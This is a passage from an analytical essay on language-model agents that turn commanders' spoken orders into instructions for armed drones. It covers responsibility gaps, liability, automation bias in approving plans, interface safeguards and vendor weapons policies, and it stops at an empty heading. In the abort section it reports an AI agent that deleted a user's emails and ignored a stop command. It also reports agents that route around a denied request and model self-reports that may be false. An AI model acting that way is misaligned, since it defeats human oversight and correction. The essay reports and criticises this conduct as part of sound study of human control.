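In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that agents built on language models are useful to armed forces because they take initiative, interpret unstructured information, break goals into smaller ones and remember earlier events. She thinks these same features move authority from people to software. Some of this authority is "normative", the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and the rest is "epistemic", the right and duty to form the beliefs on which people act.

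One of her examples resembles the crossing order. A commander tells an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", and the agent creates its own tasks for surveilling the sector, identifying threats and intercepting them. When a new radar track appears, it reorders those tasks without waiting for a human. The commander's intention was real, but the agent turned it into something more specific that the commander never considered.

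Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must be among the main things people would cite to explain an outcome. She gives the example of a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left the man's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

Her paper concerns software that combines battlefield information and manages forces. It does not work through individual spoken orders, so applying her standard to the three orders is an inference. If the drones hit the tank by the pump house, the explanation is that the officer chose it. If they hit a truck near the crossing, the best explanation is that the model interpreted "hold" to include stopping trucks. If they hit a vehicle that left the wood, the officer's choice of category explains the attack quite well if the vehicle was a troop carrier, but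 rather badly if it was an aid agency's car.

The argument is stronger without the claim that the model exercises judgement, because it is enough to show that the officer did not choose which road the drones searched. A coin can settle that choice without judging anything, and perhaps a language model does the same. That would do little to help the officer, because nobody would then have judged which road to search, and people who demand meaningful human control want a person to make that judgement.

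The third premise limits the argument to choices that affect whom a drone may harm, such as how broadly a target category is defined. An autopilot settles thousands of details on every flight, but the argument does not apply to those that have no such effect, like which side of a tree the drone passes. A route over a village that increases the danger from a crash is a borderline case, but such cases do not make the clear ones doubtful.

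A more serious objection is that people already exercised their judgement when they designed and tested the system. Davidovic replies that at some point human judgement is too far from the outcome to explain it, especially if the agent revises its plan as circumstances change. This reply is persuasive for the crossing order, because no developer can have had this river in mind. It is less persuasive when people set a specific rule in advance. If staff excluded civilian armoured cars from the target category last week, their decision explains why the drones did not attack one today.

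Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She recommends relying less on human judgement as a safeguard and more on new kinds of testing and on parts of the software that no language model interprets. She may be right that no person can keep up with combining thousands of sensor readings. But orders contain few parameters, and a person can settle most of them in a minute or two before the drones take off. Her argument therefore supports keeping certain decisions away from the model, but gives little reason to stop asking people to make them.

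### The subordinate argument

Officers give captains orders like "Hold the river crossing" all the time, and nobody concludes that they have lost control of their forces. This suggests an argument that accepts that the model interprets orders and denies that this matters:

1. A commander controls an operation even when subordinates carry it out by interpreting the commander's intent.
2. A model that interprets orders stands in the same relation to the commander as a subordinate does.
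3. So the commander controls what the drones do under the model's interpretation.

The first premise describes mission command, in which leaders set a purpose, limits and a desired result and let subordinates choose the method. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues build on this practice in *Meaningful human command*, a 2026 chapter whose central phrase comes from the earlier proposal for advance control directives. They argue that "control" suits machines that people supervise closely and "command" suits machines with more autonomy.

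In their main example, which is fictional, a soldier is badly wounded and aircraft cannot reach him. The commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle, in ordinary speech, to take him to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes with different risks. The commander chooses one, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and asks to be told of any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission back before leaving. This is a good model for the translation step because the commander sees the options and sets numerical limits.

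A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance that does not get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves this afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the initiative expected of a human team. That seems right for an ambulance, since the soldier might die while it waits. But a drone that cannot reach its officer should normally hold its fire, because limits on force are of little use if they loosen when the radio link is lost.

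The second premise has a deeper problem, because no human being has judged whom to attack when a model, rather than a captain, decides what "hold" means. Mission command keeps force under human control because every person in the chain can exercise judgement, so it cannot show that control remains when software replaces one of them. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine does not trust the commander in return.

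Defenders can point out that a model, like a captain, can usefully query an order or decline it. If the model responds to the crossing order with "May the drones attack, and if so, what?", the officer has to decide, and the order becomes more like the one about the wood. An officer could also tell the drones to watch the crossing and report, and then order each attack separately. But the agents that Ji and colleagues tested usually guessed instead of asking, so a force would do better to use ordinary software that requires the missing values.

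Having the model query an order helps to restore control because a person supplies the answer, but it does not make the model accountable. A captain who fires on refugees may go to prison, which gives captains a reason to be careful and means that somebody answers for the part of the decision that the colonel left open. A model has no career or liberty to lose. If it replaces the captain, his share of the responsibility must pass to other people or disappear.

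Comparing the model to a subordinate can also mislead in law. In *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) warns against using "commander" and "command responsibility" for AI in ways that depart from international criminal law. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Since a model cannot commit a crime, calling it a subordinate does not bring its errors under that doctrine.

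### The responsibility gap

The worry that responsibility might disappear has a well-known source. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom a court should try. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot justly answer for a sufficiently autonomous weapon, because it may make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled. They may also have warned buyers that it sometimes attacks the wrong targets.
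3. The commanding officer cannot justly answer, because the order did not determine what the weapon chose.
4. The machine cannot answer, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who can act for themselves but cannot fully answer for what they do. A government could declare the officer responsible, but Sparrow thinks that would be unfair to the officer. He also thinks it would be unfair to the dead if no one answered for their deaths.

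Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft in his case had its own reasons for the attack, and that there was "no targeting error, no confusion in the machine's orders". A misread order is such a confusion, so it differs from his case. He also accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer answers for shells that land in the wrong place. By his reasoning, a language model that sometimes misreads orders probably does not create the full responsibility gap, though he does not discuss such models.

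Several authors have replied to Sparrow. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question and argue that some killer robots would be permissible. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among many people. In *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2017), Michael Robillard writes that there are "no killer robots, just us", so responsibility lies with people throughout.

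The most precise reply is Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, which rejects the step about the commanding officer. On this account, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they can give that meets both of these conditions:

- If they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

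An officer who gives the wood order controls whether vehicles leaving the wood are at risk of attack, but not whether the drones hit a particular car. The risk exists if and only if the officer gives the order. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough to help make commanders responsible for the harm, provided they had a real choice about whether to use the weapon.

This seems a good answer to Sparrow, but it does little to show that the officer has meaningful human control. Himmelreich deliberately leaves the order's content out of the definition. An officer who says "Hold the river crossing" therefore controls the risk that the drones will kill someone there, but has no idea whom. Such an officer may deserve blame for taking that risk, precisely because they did not control the attack. If Himmelreich is right, Stop Killer Robots went too far when it told delegates in March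 that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control (*Box V*, 2026).

Himmelreich also sets aside what the commander knows, which may matter most with language models. Suppose the force has told its officers that the model often misreads vague orders. An officer who then gives it a vague order near a village can hardly call the blame unfair. If the force instead assured its officers that the model was reliable, the people who gave that assurance are better candidates for blame. This part of the responsibility gap comes from ignorance, so testing and training can narrow it, whereas training officers would not affect the gap Sparrow described, which came from the machine's autonomy.

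### Who might answer for a misread order

CCW members have affirmed that humans must remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. Under this principle, the language model cannot be held accountable for a strike, but the principle does not specify which person is.

Suppose a junior officer gives the wood order, intending the drones to attack tanks and troop carriers. The model tells the drones to attack any vehicle with armour, and they kill three aid workers in an armoured car. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) opens with a different case, in which an AI system wrongly flags a building as a weapons store and missiles destroy it. The attackers in that case hit the building they meant to hit but were wrong about what it was, whereas the officer never meant to attack a car like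 this. The table sets out what each candidate's liability would generally require and which records would bear on it.

| Who might answer | Fault or knowledge required | Records that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker | For a war crime, intent or knowledge, and on some views recklessness | The spoken order, what the speaker saw, and earlier misreadings they knew about |
| Commander | Knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it | Reports that reached the commander, and the response to them |
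| Integrator (the firm that connected the model to the drones) | For compensation, usually carelessness or a defective product | Tests, default settings and warnings to the armed force |
| Vendor of the model | For compensation, usually carelessness or a defective product | Known failures, and what the vendor disclosed about them |
| State | A breach of international law by people whose acts count as the state's, with no separate need for fault unless the rule itself requires it | All of these, plus the weapons review |

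The officer who gave the order would probably not be guilty of a war crime. Bo (2022) explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a court must find that the person launched an unlawful attack with some form of intent or knowledge. This officer intended to attack enemy armour. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) can be enough. If it can, the case may depend on whether the officer knew how the model tended to interpret "armoured vehicle".

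The officer would be in a much worse position if they saw the aid agency's car on the screen and did nothing. According to the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, a person might commit a war crime by failing to halt such an attack, but only if they were able to supervise the weapon and stop it. Jamming that cuts the video link could therefore remove this form of liability. Giving the order is still the officer's act, whatever the model does with it. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories under which the strike could count as the weapon's own act, but they fit poorly with a translation layer that acts only on a person's order.

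The officer's commander is even harder to hold criminally liable. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that command responsibility requires that the commander was the offender's superior, knew or should have known of the crime, and failed to prevent or repress it. Although "should have known" is a lower standard than intent, the commander had no crime to prevent if the junior officer committed none. Other ways of holding leaders liable have a similar difficulty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) observes that doctrines such as ordering and planning a crime largely assume that human beings commit it. A commander who ignored reports of misread orders might still face military discipline for negligence, which does not require a war crime.

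The integrator's engineers made many of the decisions that led to the strike, including choosing the default settings and not requiring the model to request clarification of "armoured vehicle". SIPRI (2022) points out that several people set a weapon's parameters, some of them at the design stage. A war crimes charge against the engineers would almost certainly fail because they knew nothing about these aid workers. A claim for compensation is more plausible, but American courts recognise a defence for contractors that built what the government specified and warned it of dangers they knew about. An integrator that had seen such misreadings in testing and had not warned the government would have trouble using that defence.

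Sparrow thinks that makers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass responsibility to those who use it anyway. By that reasoning, a vendor that publishes how often its model guesses when an order is vague has a stronger claim to have passed on responsibility than one that advertises only its successes. The vendor's promises about weapons may not help much. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' red lines set a very low bar because they focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. A company could keep to its red lines while its model misread human officers' orders.

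The state is the most likely to be legally responsible. Under the general rules that SIPRI (2022) sets out, it is responsible when its armed forces breach its obligations, and nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was at fault unless the obligation requires it. An honest and reasonable mistake does not always breach IHL, but attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets. Using a model that often misreads vague orders, without checking its output, would probably not meet that requirement. The legal standard is not settled. In a post published by the ICRC (2023), SIPRI researchers warned that violations will remain hard to identify until states clarify what IHL permits and requires with autonomous weapons.

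*State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* emphasises that state and individual responsibility can apply to the same strike. Here, though, the state may be the only party that clearly answers for it. The families might receive an apology and money if they can find a court or government willing to deal with their claim, but perhaps nobody would be punished. Whether that leaves a gap in responsibility depends on what people want from it. The outcome may satisfy someone who wants compensation and safer software, but not someone who thinks a person should answer for every wrongful killing.

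### What the logs would have to show

Good records help with most of these claims. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that an AI's decisions can be easier to trace than a human's, because software can record the information it used and the options it rejected. On this view, the record provides evidence for holding a commander to account and does not excuse them. It is plausible that records can show what went into a model and what came out, but less plausible that they can show why the model produced a given output.

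An ordinary flight log might show that the drones had instructions to attack vehicles with armour, but not whether the officer, a preset rule or the model had made the category that wide. The log should therefore label the source of every parameter, much as the table of three orders does. It should also show when the car first came into view and whether the link was working, so that investigators can tell whether anyone had a chance to stop the attack.

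An investigator can also give a saved copy of the model the same order again under the same conditions, which is impossible with a soldier. Suppose the model misreads the wood order in one replay out of five. If the force had tried that order 20 times before using the system, it would have had about a 99% chance of seeing at least one misreading (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.988). That would be strong evidence that somebody should have known about the problem.

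The replay works only if the force has kept everything that affected the model's answer. Davidovic notes that an agent with a changing memory may respond differently to situations that look identical to an observer. Investigators would need that memory as it was when the officer spoke, the exact version of the model, and its settings. If the model ran on a vendor's servers and the vendor has since deleted that version, nobody can run the replay.

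## Can a human confirmation step restore control?

In a confirmation step, the software shows the commander its plan and waits for approval before any drone moves. This restores control over a misread order only if the commander notices the mistake. The officer who ordered attacks on "any armoured vehicle" could have narrowed the model's category if they had seen that it included aid agencies' cars. But experiments suggest that people often miss such mistakes.

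Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, has already contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) also attribute the accidents partly to the military's habit of relying on the automated settings.

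### How well do people check a machine?

Horowitz and Kahn studied the bias in a military task by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft with some features hidden and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw a suggested answer from a fictional AI or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their own answer.

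People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants got only 53% right during practice, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser.

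Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured the harm more directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier trials, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The AI was wrong in about half of the easier trials, so when it was wrong, it misled cadets about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar.

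Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The advice was correct only half the time, so people would have rejected nine out of ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Still, rejecting correct advice can be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the plane down.

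People do not seem to be much better at checking language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors with training in AI diagnosed cases with a model's help. Those given some flawed recommendations scored 73%, against 85% for those given error-free ones.

Approving a drone mission is more like approving a plan than a diagnosis. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested plan approval with 248 people and everyday tasks such as paying a bill. The model's plans for three of the six tasks were flawed, and participants distrusted those plans in only 3% to 27% of cases. In one task, the user asked for two currency exchanges. The plan put both into a single step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped an exchange. The task failed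 every time when nobody could edit the plan, and it succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time when people could. Editing also spoiled some good plans, so average quality fell slightly. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but people would not be any better at spotting those that remained.

The design of the confirmation prompt makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an AI agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. For example, a user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. Volunteers approved 55% of the bad requests when an ordinary prompt described only the next action, but 24% when the prompt quoted the original instruction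 and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. They also refused slightly more of the good requests with the more detailed prompt.

If a model misread 10 orders in 100 and commanders missed errors at these rates, they would approve five or six of the misread orders with the ordinary prompt and two or three with the better display. Real rates could well be worse, because volunteers who see a bad request every other time in a 20-minute study have reason to stay alert. By contrast, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate, so people may supervise a better model less carefully.

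A commander checking their own order knows what they meant, which gives them one advantage over most of these participants. If they had a particular tank in mind and the screen marks a different one, they can see the mismatch without having to work out the right answer. They don't have this advantage for anything they had not thought about, such as how far the drones may follow a vehicle.

### Brief approvals in Gaza

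The best-known reports of hurried approval in war concern Lavender, a system Israeli forces used in Gaza to mark suspected militants. According to Fortune (2024), assassinations had historically required a thorough assessment and a finding that the target was a senior Hamas operative. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that officers had received sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence. One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), said staff were often only a "rubber stamp". The source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that officers approved targets this way despite knowing that Lavender misidentified people.

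The Israeli military disputes this. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

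Both accounts could be partly true, since a directive can require a check that staff skip under pressure. The reports rest on unnamed sources, and the reply describes rules, which are weak evidence of what staff did. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the claim about seconds was probably wrong and that the important factor was how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, more time would not have solved the problem, because officers would still have applied the same loose standard. Neither account describes a language model interpreting an order, but both are relevant to any system that relies on a person's approval.

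### Fifteen seconds for each target

Suppose one operator supervises twenty drones, and each drone proposes one target every five minutes. The operator receives four proposals a minute, which leaves fifteen seconds for each.

In that time the operator must check distinction and proportionality and take precautions. For a minivan, that can mean working out who is inside, how many civilians are nearby, and whether waiting would put fewer of them in danger. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had seven or ten seconds just to compare three features of an aircraft with a guide.

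Civilian experiments give some idea of how long real checking takes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology firm reviewed an AI agent's answers to research questions. The table shows how many drones one person could supervise at the speeds people reached if each drone proposed a target every 300 seconds.

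| Type of check | Typical time | Bad results accepted | Drones per operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary approval prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 16 seconds | 55% | 18 |
| Display of combined effects (Hossain and colleagues) | 33 seconds | 24% | 9 |
| Review of an agent's whole answer (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 221 seconds | 46% | 1 |

The rows suggest that an operator with fifteen seconds would be working at about the speed of people who approved more than half of the bad requests. They do not show that slower checks are worse, because the tasks differed. None of the checks involved weighing civilian deaths.

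Fifteen seconds is also only an average. If proposals arrive at random, two or more will arrive in about a quarter of all fifteen-second periods (1 − 2/e ≈ 0.26), and the operator will have to hurry or fall behind. A force could add operators, but if each check took two minutes, four proposals a minute would require eight operators for the twenty drones. The force would then lose much of the staff saving that makes swarms attractive.

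Fifteen seconds might be enough to approve a target if staff had already done most of the checking. For example, if they have established that a plain contains enemy tanks and no civilians, the operator only has to confirm that the drone has found a tank. Approving each target this quickly can therefore supplement good planning but not replace it.

### What the interface can do

Confirming an order is a better use of a commander's time than approving a stream of targets, because one order may cover an hour of flying. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026), from the Belgian Royal Military Academy, proposes an interface built around this idea. The software turns a short command, such as "send two drones to patrol the perimeter", into a structured task and summarises the planned actions before the drones carry them out. The operator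 can then inspect, change or abort the mission. The paper reports no tests with users, so evidence for the interface's features has to come from other sources.

#### Reading back the order

Read-back is meant to catch misheard and misinterpreted words. In aviation, pilots repeat a controller's instructions so that the controller can correct any mistakes. This works only if the controller notices the mistake and the pilots hear the correction. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM co-pilot read back a route clearance and added that the plane was at take-off. The controller said "OK" and then told the crew to wait, but another radio transmission garbled the instruction to wait. The KLM plane hit a Pan Am jet on the runway, and 583 people died.

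A drone's read-back should show more than the commander's words. If the model repeats "the tank by the pump house", the commander will agree, even if the model is about to send the drones to a water tank. A marked picture of the target would expose the mistake. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should produce the read-back from the instructions the drones will receive, because the model's own account may be false, as DroneServer's trials showed.

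Jamming does not affect a read-back before takeoff. During flight, an order may reach the drones but jamming may block the read-back. The drones should then ignore the new order until the commander confirms it.

#### Showing what the model supplied

An interface can also highlight the values that the model supplied to fill gaps in the order, but the evidence on this is discouraging. In an early trial by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated one for six participants, only three of whom noticed. The researchers then built a display that listed the agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence.

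Accuracy was 77% with the new display, which listed assumptions, and 73% without it. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers in both cases, so the gain came entirely from recognising correct answers. With the list, their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The sample was tiny, but listing assumptions may reassure people more than it helps them.

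Having commanders enter important values themselves would probably be safer than having them confirm the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including doctors, deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, so a commander who sees the model suggest "three hours" may accept it. Once jamming cuts the link, nobody can see or supply new values, so the software should stop the model from changing the important ones.

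#### Restricting the vocabulary

De Cubber and Doroftei allow only certain types of task, such as observing, patrolling or exploring an area, and their software avoids assuming anything the operator has not stated. An order with a vague verb, such as "hold the river crossing", would either match a defined task or be refused. The restriction also keeps working when the link is jammed, because the set of permitted tasks does not depend on it.

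A fixed vocabulary, like a validator, cannot stop the system from choosing the wrong white lorry. De Cubber and Doroftei acknowledge that a more expressive interface may be less predictable. For weapons, it makes sense to give up some expressiveness, because having to rephrase a rejected order is a smaller problem than a mistaken strike that cannot be undone.

#### Fixing limits on area and time

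Limits reduce the damage from errors that everyone has missed, but they have to forbid actions rather than require approval for them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let one group of participants set rules in advance for an AI assistant, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The assistant later carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and participants had approved 133 of them. This group blocked less overreach than people who reviewed every action one by one. A rule that drones must ask before leaving their search area may therefore protect civilians less than a rule that they may never leave it.

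Onboard software can enforce limits after the link fails, so these limits are especially valuable under jamming. But an area limit works only while the drone can determine its position, and an enemy may jam satellite positioning as well. Limits on time and on the number of attacks do not depend on position, so a force should use them alongside the area limit.

#### Keeping an abort

An abort command helps when someone notices a mistake late or when the situation changes, such as when a school bus arrives beside the target. The stop command should bypass the language model. Yan describes an AI agent that deleted a safety researcher's emails after she had told it to confirm before acting, and that kept going when she told it to stop. A refusal also has to be final. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents often look for another route after a person denies a request, which could mean proposing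 the same truck again with a different drone.

An ordinary abort command cannot reach the drones once the enemy has jammed the link. A force could instead require the drones to hold fire unless they keep receiving permission. That would preserve the commander's control, but the enemy could then stop any attack by jamming the link. Commanders would be under strong pressure to switch the requirement off, probably in the same battles where jamming would prevent anyone from correcting a misread order.

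### Could a language interface improve control?

One argument for giving orders in ordinary language is that it can free the operator's attention. De Cubber and Doroftei point out that joysticks, waypoints and screens full of settings demand a lot of attention, particularly from someone with several drones. An operator who is busy steering may not notice people walking towards the target. If operators can direct the flying with a short spoken order, they can spend that time watching the scene and judging whether the attack should go ahead.

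Speech may also make people state their limits more often. A pilot who steers by hand may never state them, and an order such as "Watch the bridge for ten minutes, stay east of the river and don't attack anything" is easy to say but takes much longer to enter through menus. With a good read-back, the commander would see each limit on a map before takeoff, and the force would have a record of what the commander approved.

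This argument is plausible, and automation bias does not refute it, because people make mistakes with menus too. A fair test would compare spoken orders with menus for the same missions and count the errors that reach the drones. De Cubber and Doroftei have not run such a test, and none of the experiments above compared the two.

Speech may also save less attention than it seems to, because careful checking uses up some of the effort saved. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people rated the workload at about 27 out of 100 with the ordinary prompt and 43 with the display that led to the fewest bad approvals. De Cubber and Doroftei also propose reporting progress in broad terms and leaving out detailed flight data, which reduces the load but can hide mistakes. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of an agent's work, people caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart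 of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist that compared the result with the request.

Much depends on how armed forces use any operator attention they save. An operator who used to fly one drone and now directs two by voice may well have more control over both. If the force instead assigns that operator twenty drones, the operator is back to fifteen seconds for each target.

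## Can a vendor's acceptable-use policy keep people in control?

An acceptable-use policy is a vendor's set of rules on what customers may do with its model. Commanders often fail to notice when a model misreads an order, so vendors could help by refusing to supply models for weapons, or by supplying them only on conditions that keep a person in charge. Whether such rules work depends on their wording, their exceptions for governments, and whether the vendor can find out what its customers are doing.

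### What the companies forbid

Two of the most detailed policies changed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its services to develop, buy or use weapons, including conventional ones, or for any national security purpose that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, forbids developing or operating software for a weapon's targeting, fire control or engagement, and putting weapons on drones. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications and says the company drew on misuse it had seen over the past year, including in weapons development.

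Until January 2024, OpenAI had a stricter policy that banned all "military and warfare" uses. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* reported that the company quietly deleted those words on 10 January but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, said OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. OpenAI's changelog says only that the January 2024 revision made the policies clearer and more specific to each service, so someone who relied on it would not learn that the company no longer banned all military uses.

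Google made a similar reversal more openly. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise on 4 February 2025. Its new principles include "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law.

Meta's policy for its open-weight Llama models bans military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Anduril. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that prohibited any military use. In January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what the software is used for.

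The table compares the texts. Companies rewrite them often, so each row holds only for the date given.

| Company and text | Wording on weapons | Exception for governments | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Case by case, for approved partners | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bans weapons software, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement" | Contracts tailored to certain governments | Anthropic's Safeguards Team |
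| Google, AI principles, February 2025 | No pledge against weapons | None needed | Google, which wrote the principles for itself |
| Meta, Llama 4 policy, April 2025 | Bans military and warfare uses and weapon development | US national security agencies and their contractors, and later some allies | Meta, through its licence |
| xAI, acceptable-use policy, January 2025 | Bans critically harming human life and developing weapons of mass destruction | None stated | xAI |
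| Mistral, Large 3 licence (Apache 2.0), December 2025 | None | None needed | Nobody, for downloaded copies |
| Amazon, responsible AI policy, 2025 | Bans lethal functions in a weapon "without human authorization or control" | None stated | Amazon |
| DeepSeek, R1 licence (MIT), January 2025 | None | None needed | Nobody |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 licence (Apache 2.0), April 2025 | None | None needed | Nobody |
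| Moonshot, Kimi K2 licence (modified MIT), July 2025 | None | None needed | Moonshot, but only for a rule on crediting the model in very large products |

### Would the rules allow a model to interpret an order to armed drones?

Suppose a defence firm with no special agreement wants a model to translate the officer's order to attack any armoured vehicle that leaves the wood before dusk. OpenAI's rules would forbid this because the firm would be using the model to use a weapon, and Anthropic's and Meta's rules would forbid it too. Amazon's rule probably would not, since it requires only authorisation or control and the officer has authorised the attack. xAI's ban on harming human life could cover the order if xAI applied the ban to lawful combat, but that seems unlikely because the company has entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. The Apache and MIT licences would allow it.

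Orders that only move the drones are harder to classify. One of the contest's sample orders told five vehicles to take up a formation, which involves no targeting. But a drone that explodes on impact is itself a weapon, so software that steers it operates a weapon, and Anthropic's wording seems to cover that. A reusable aircraft that carries a missile is less clear, because one could argue that the model operates the aircraft while somebody else operates the missile.

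Armed forces can often negotiate exceptions to a vendor's acceptable-use policy. OpenAI limits each exception to the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with a government if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately reduce the possible harm. The contract therefore matters more for a military customer than the published policy, which is the starting point for negotiations. Governments and vendors rarely publish these contracts in full.

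#### Different ideas of an autonomous weapon

OpenAI's 2026 principles for national security partnerships rule out systems that "autonomously identify, select, and engage targets", nearly the same verbs that states in Geneva used to describe what an autonomous weapon can do without an operator's intervention. But the ban applies only if the system lacks appropriate human authorisation and human-defined limits. Under the principles, human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must instead make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and the other constraints on use.

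By that standard, OpenAI could support drones that carry out the wood order, although states would class them as an autonomous weapon system. It could not support the order to hold the river crossing, because nobody has decided what type of target the drones may attack. The standard is close to the approach of SIPRI and the ICRC, which relies heavily on limits set in advance. However, OpenAI's list does not include the number of attacks.

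The requirement of an informed decision could strengthen human control over how the model translates orders into drone instructions. An officer who never saw that the model had filled in a search time of three hours has not made an informed decision about duration. OpenAI also wants judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and recognises that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. If the company applied this wording strictly, it would have to refuse any system that hides the values the model supplies. There is no public information on how strictly it does so.

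Anthropic objects to "fully autonomous" weapons, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in a statement of 26 February 2026 as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. This definition is narrower than the states' description. An officer who gives the wood order has taken some part in the attack, so whether they are "out of the loop entirely" depends on how one defines the loop, which was DiNapoli's complaint about the label. The narrower definition also explains how Anthropic could offer to coordinate a swarm that might eventually be lethal without contradicting its own objection.

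#### Stricter rules for a civilian drone

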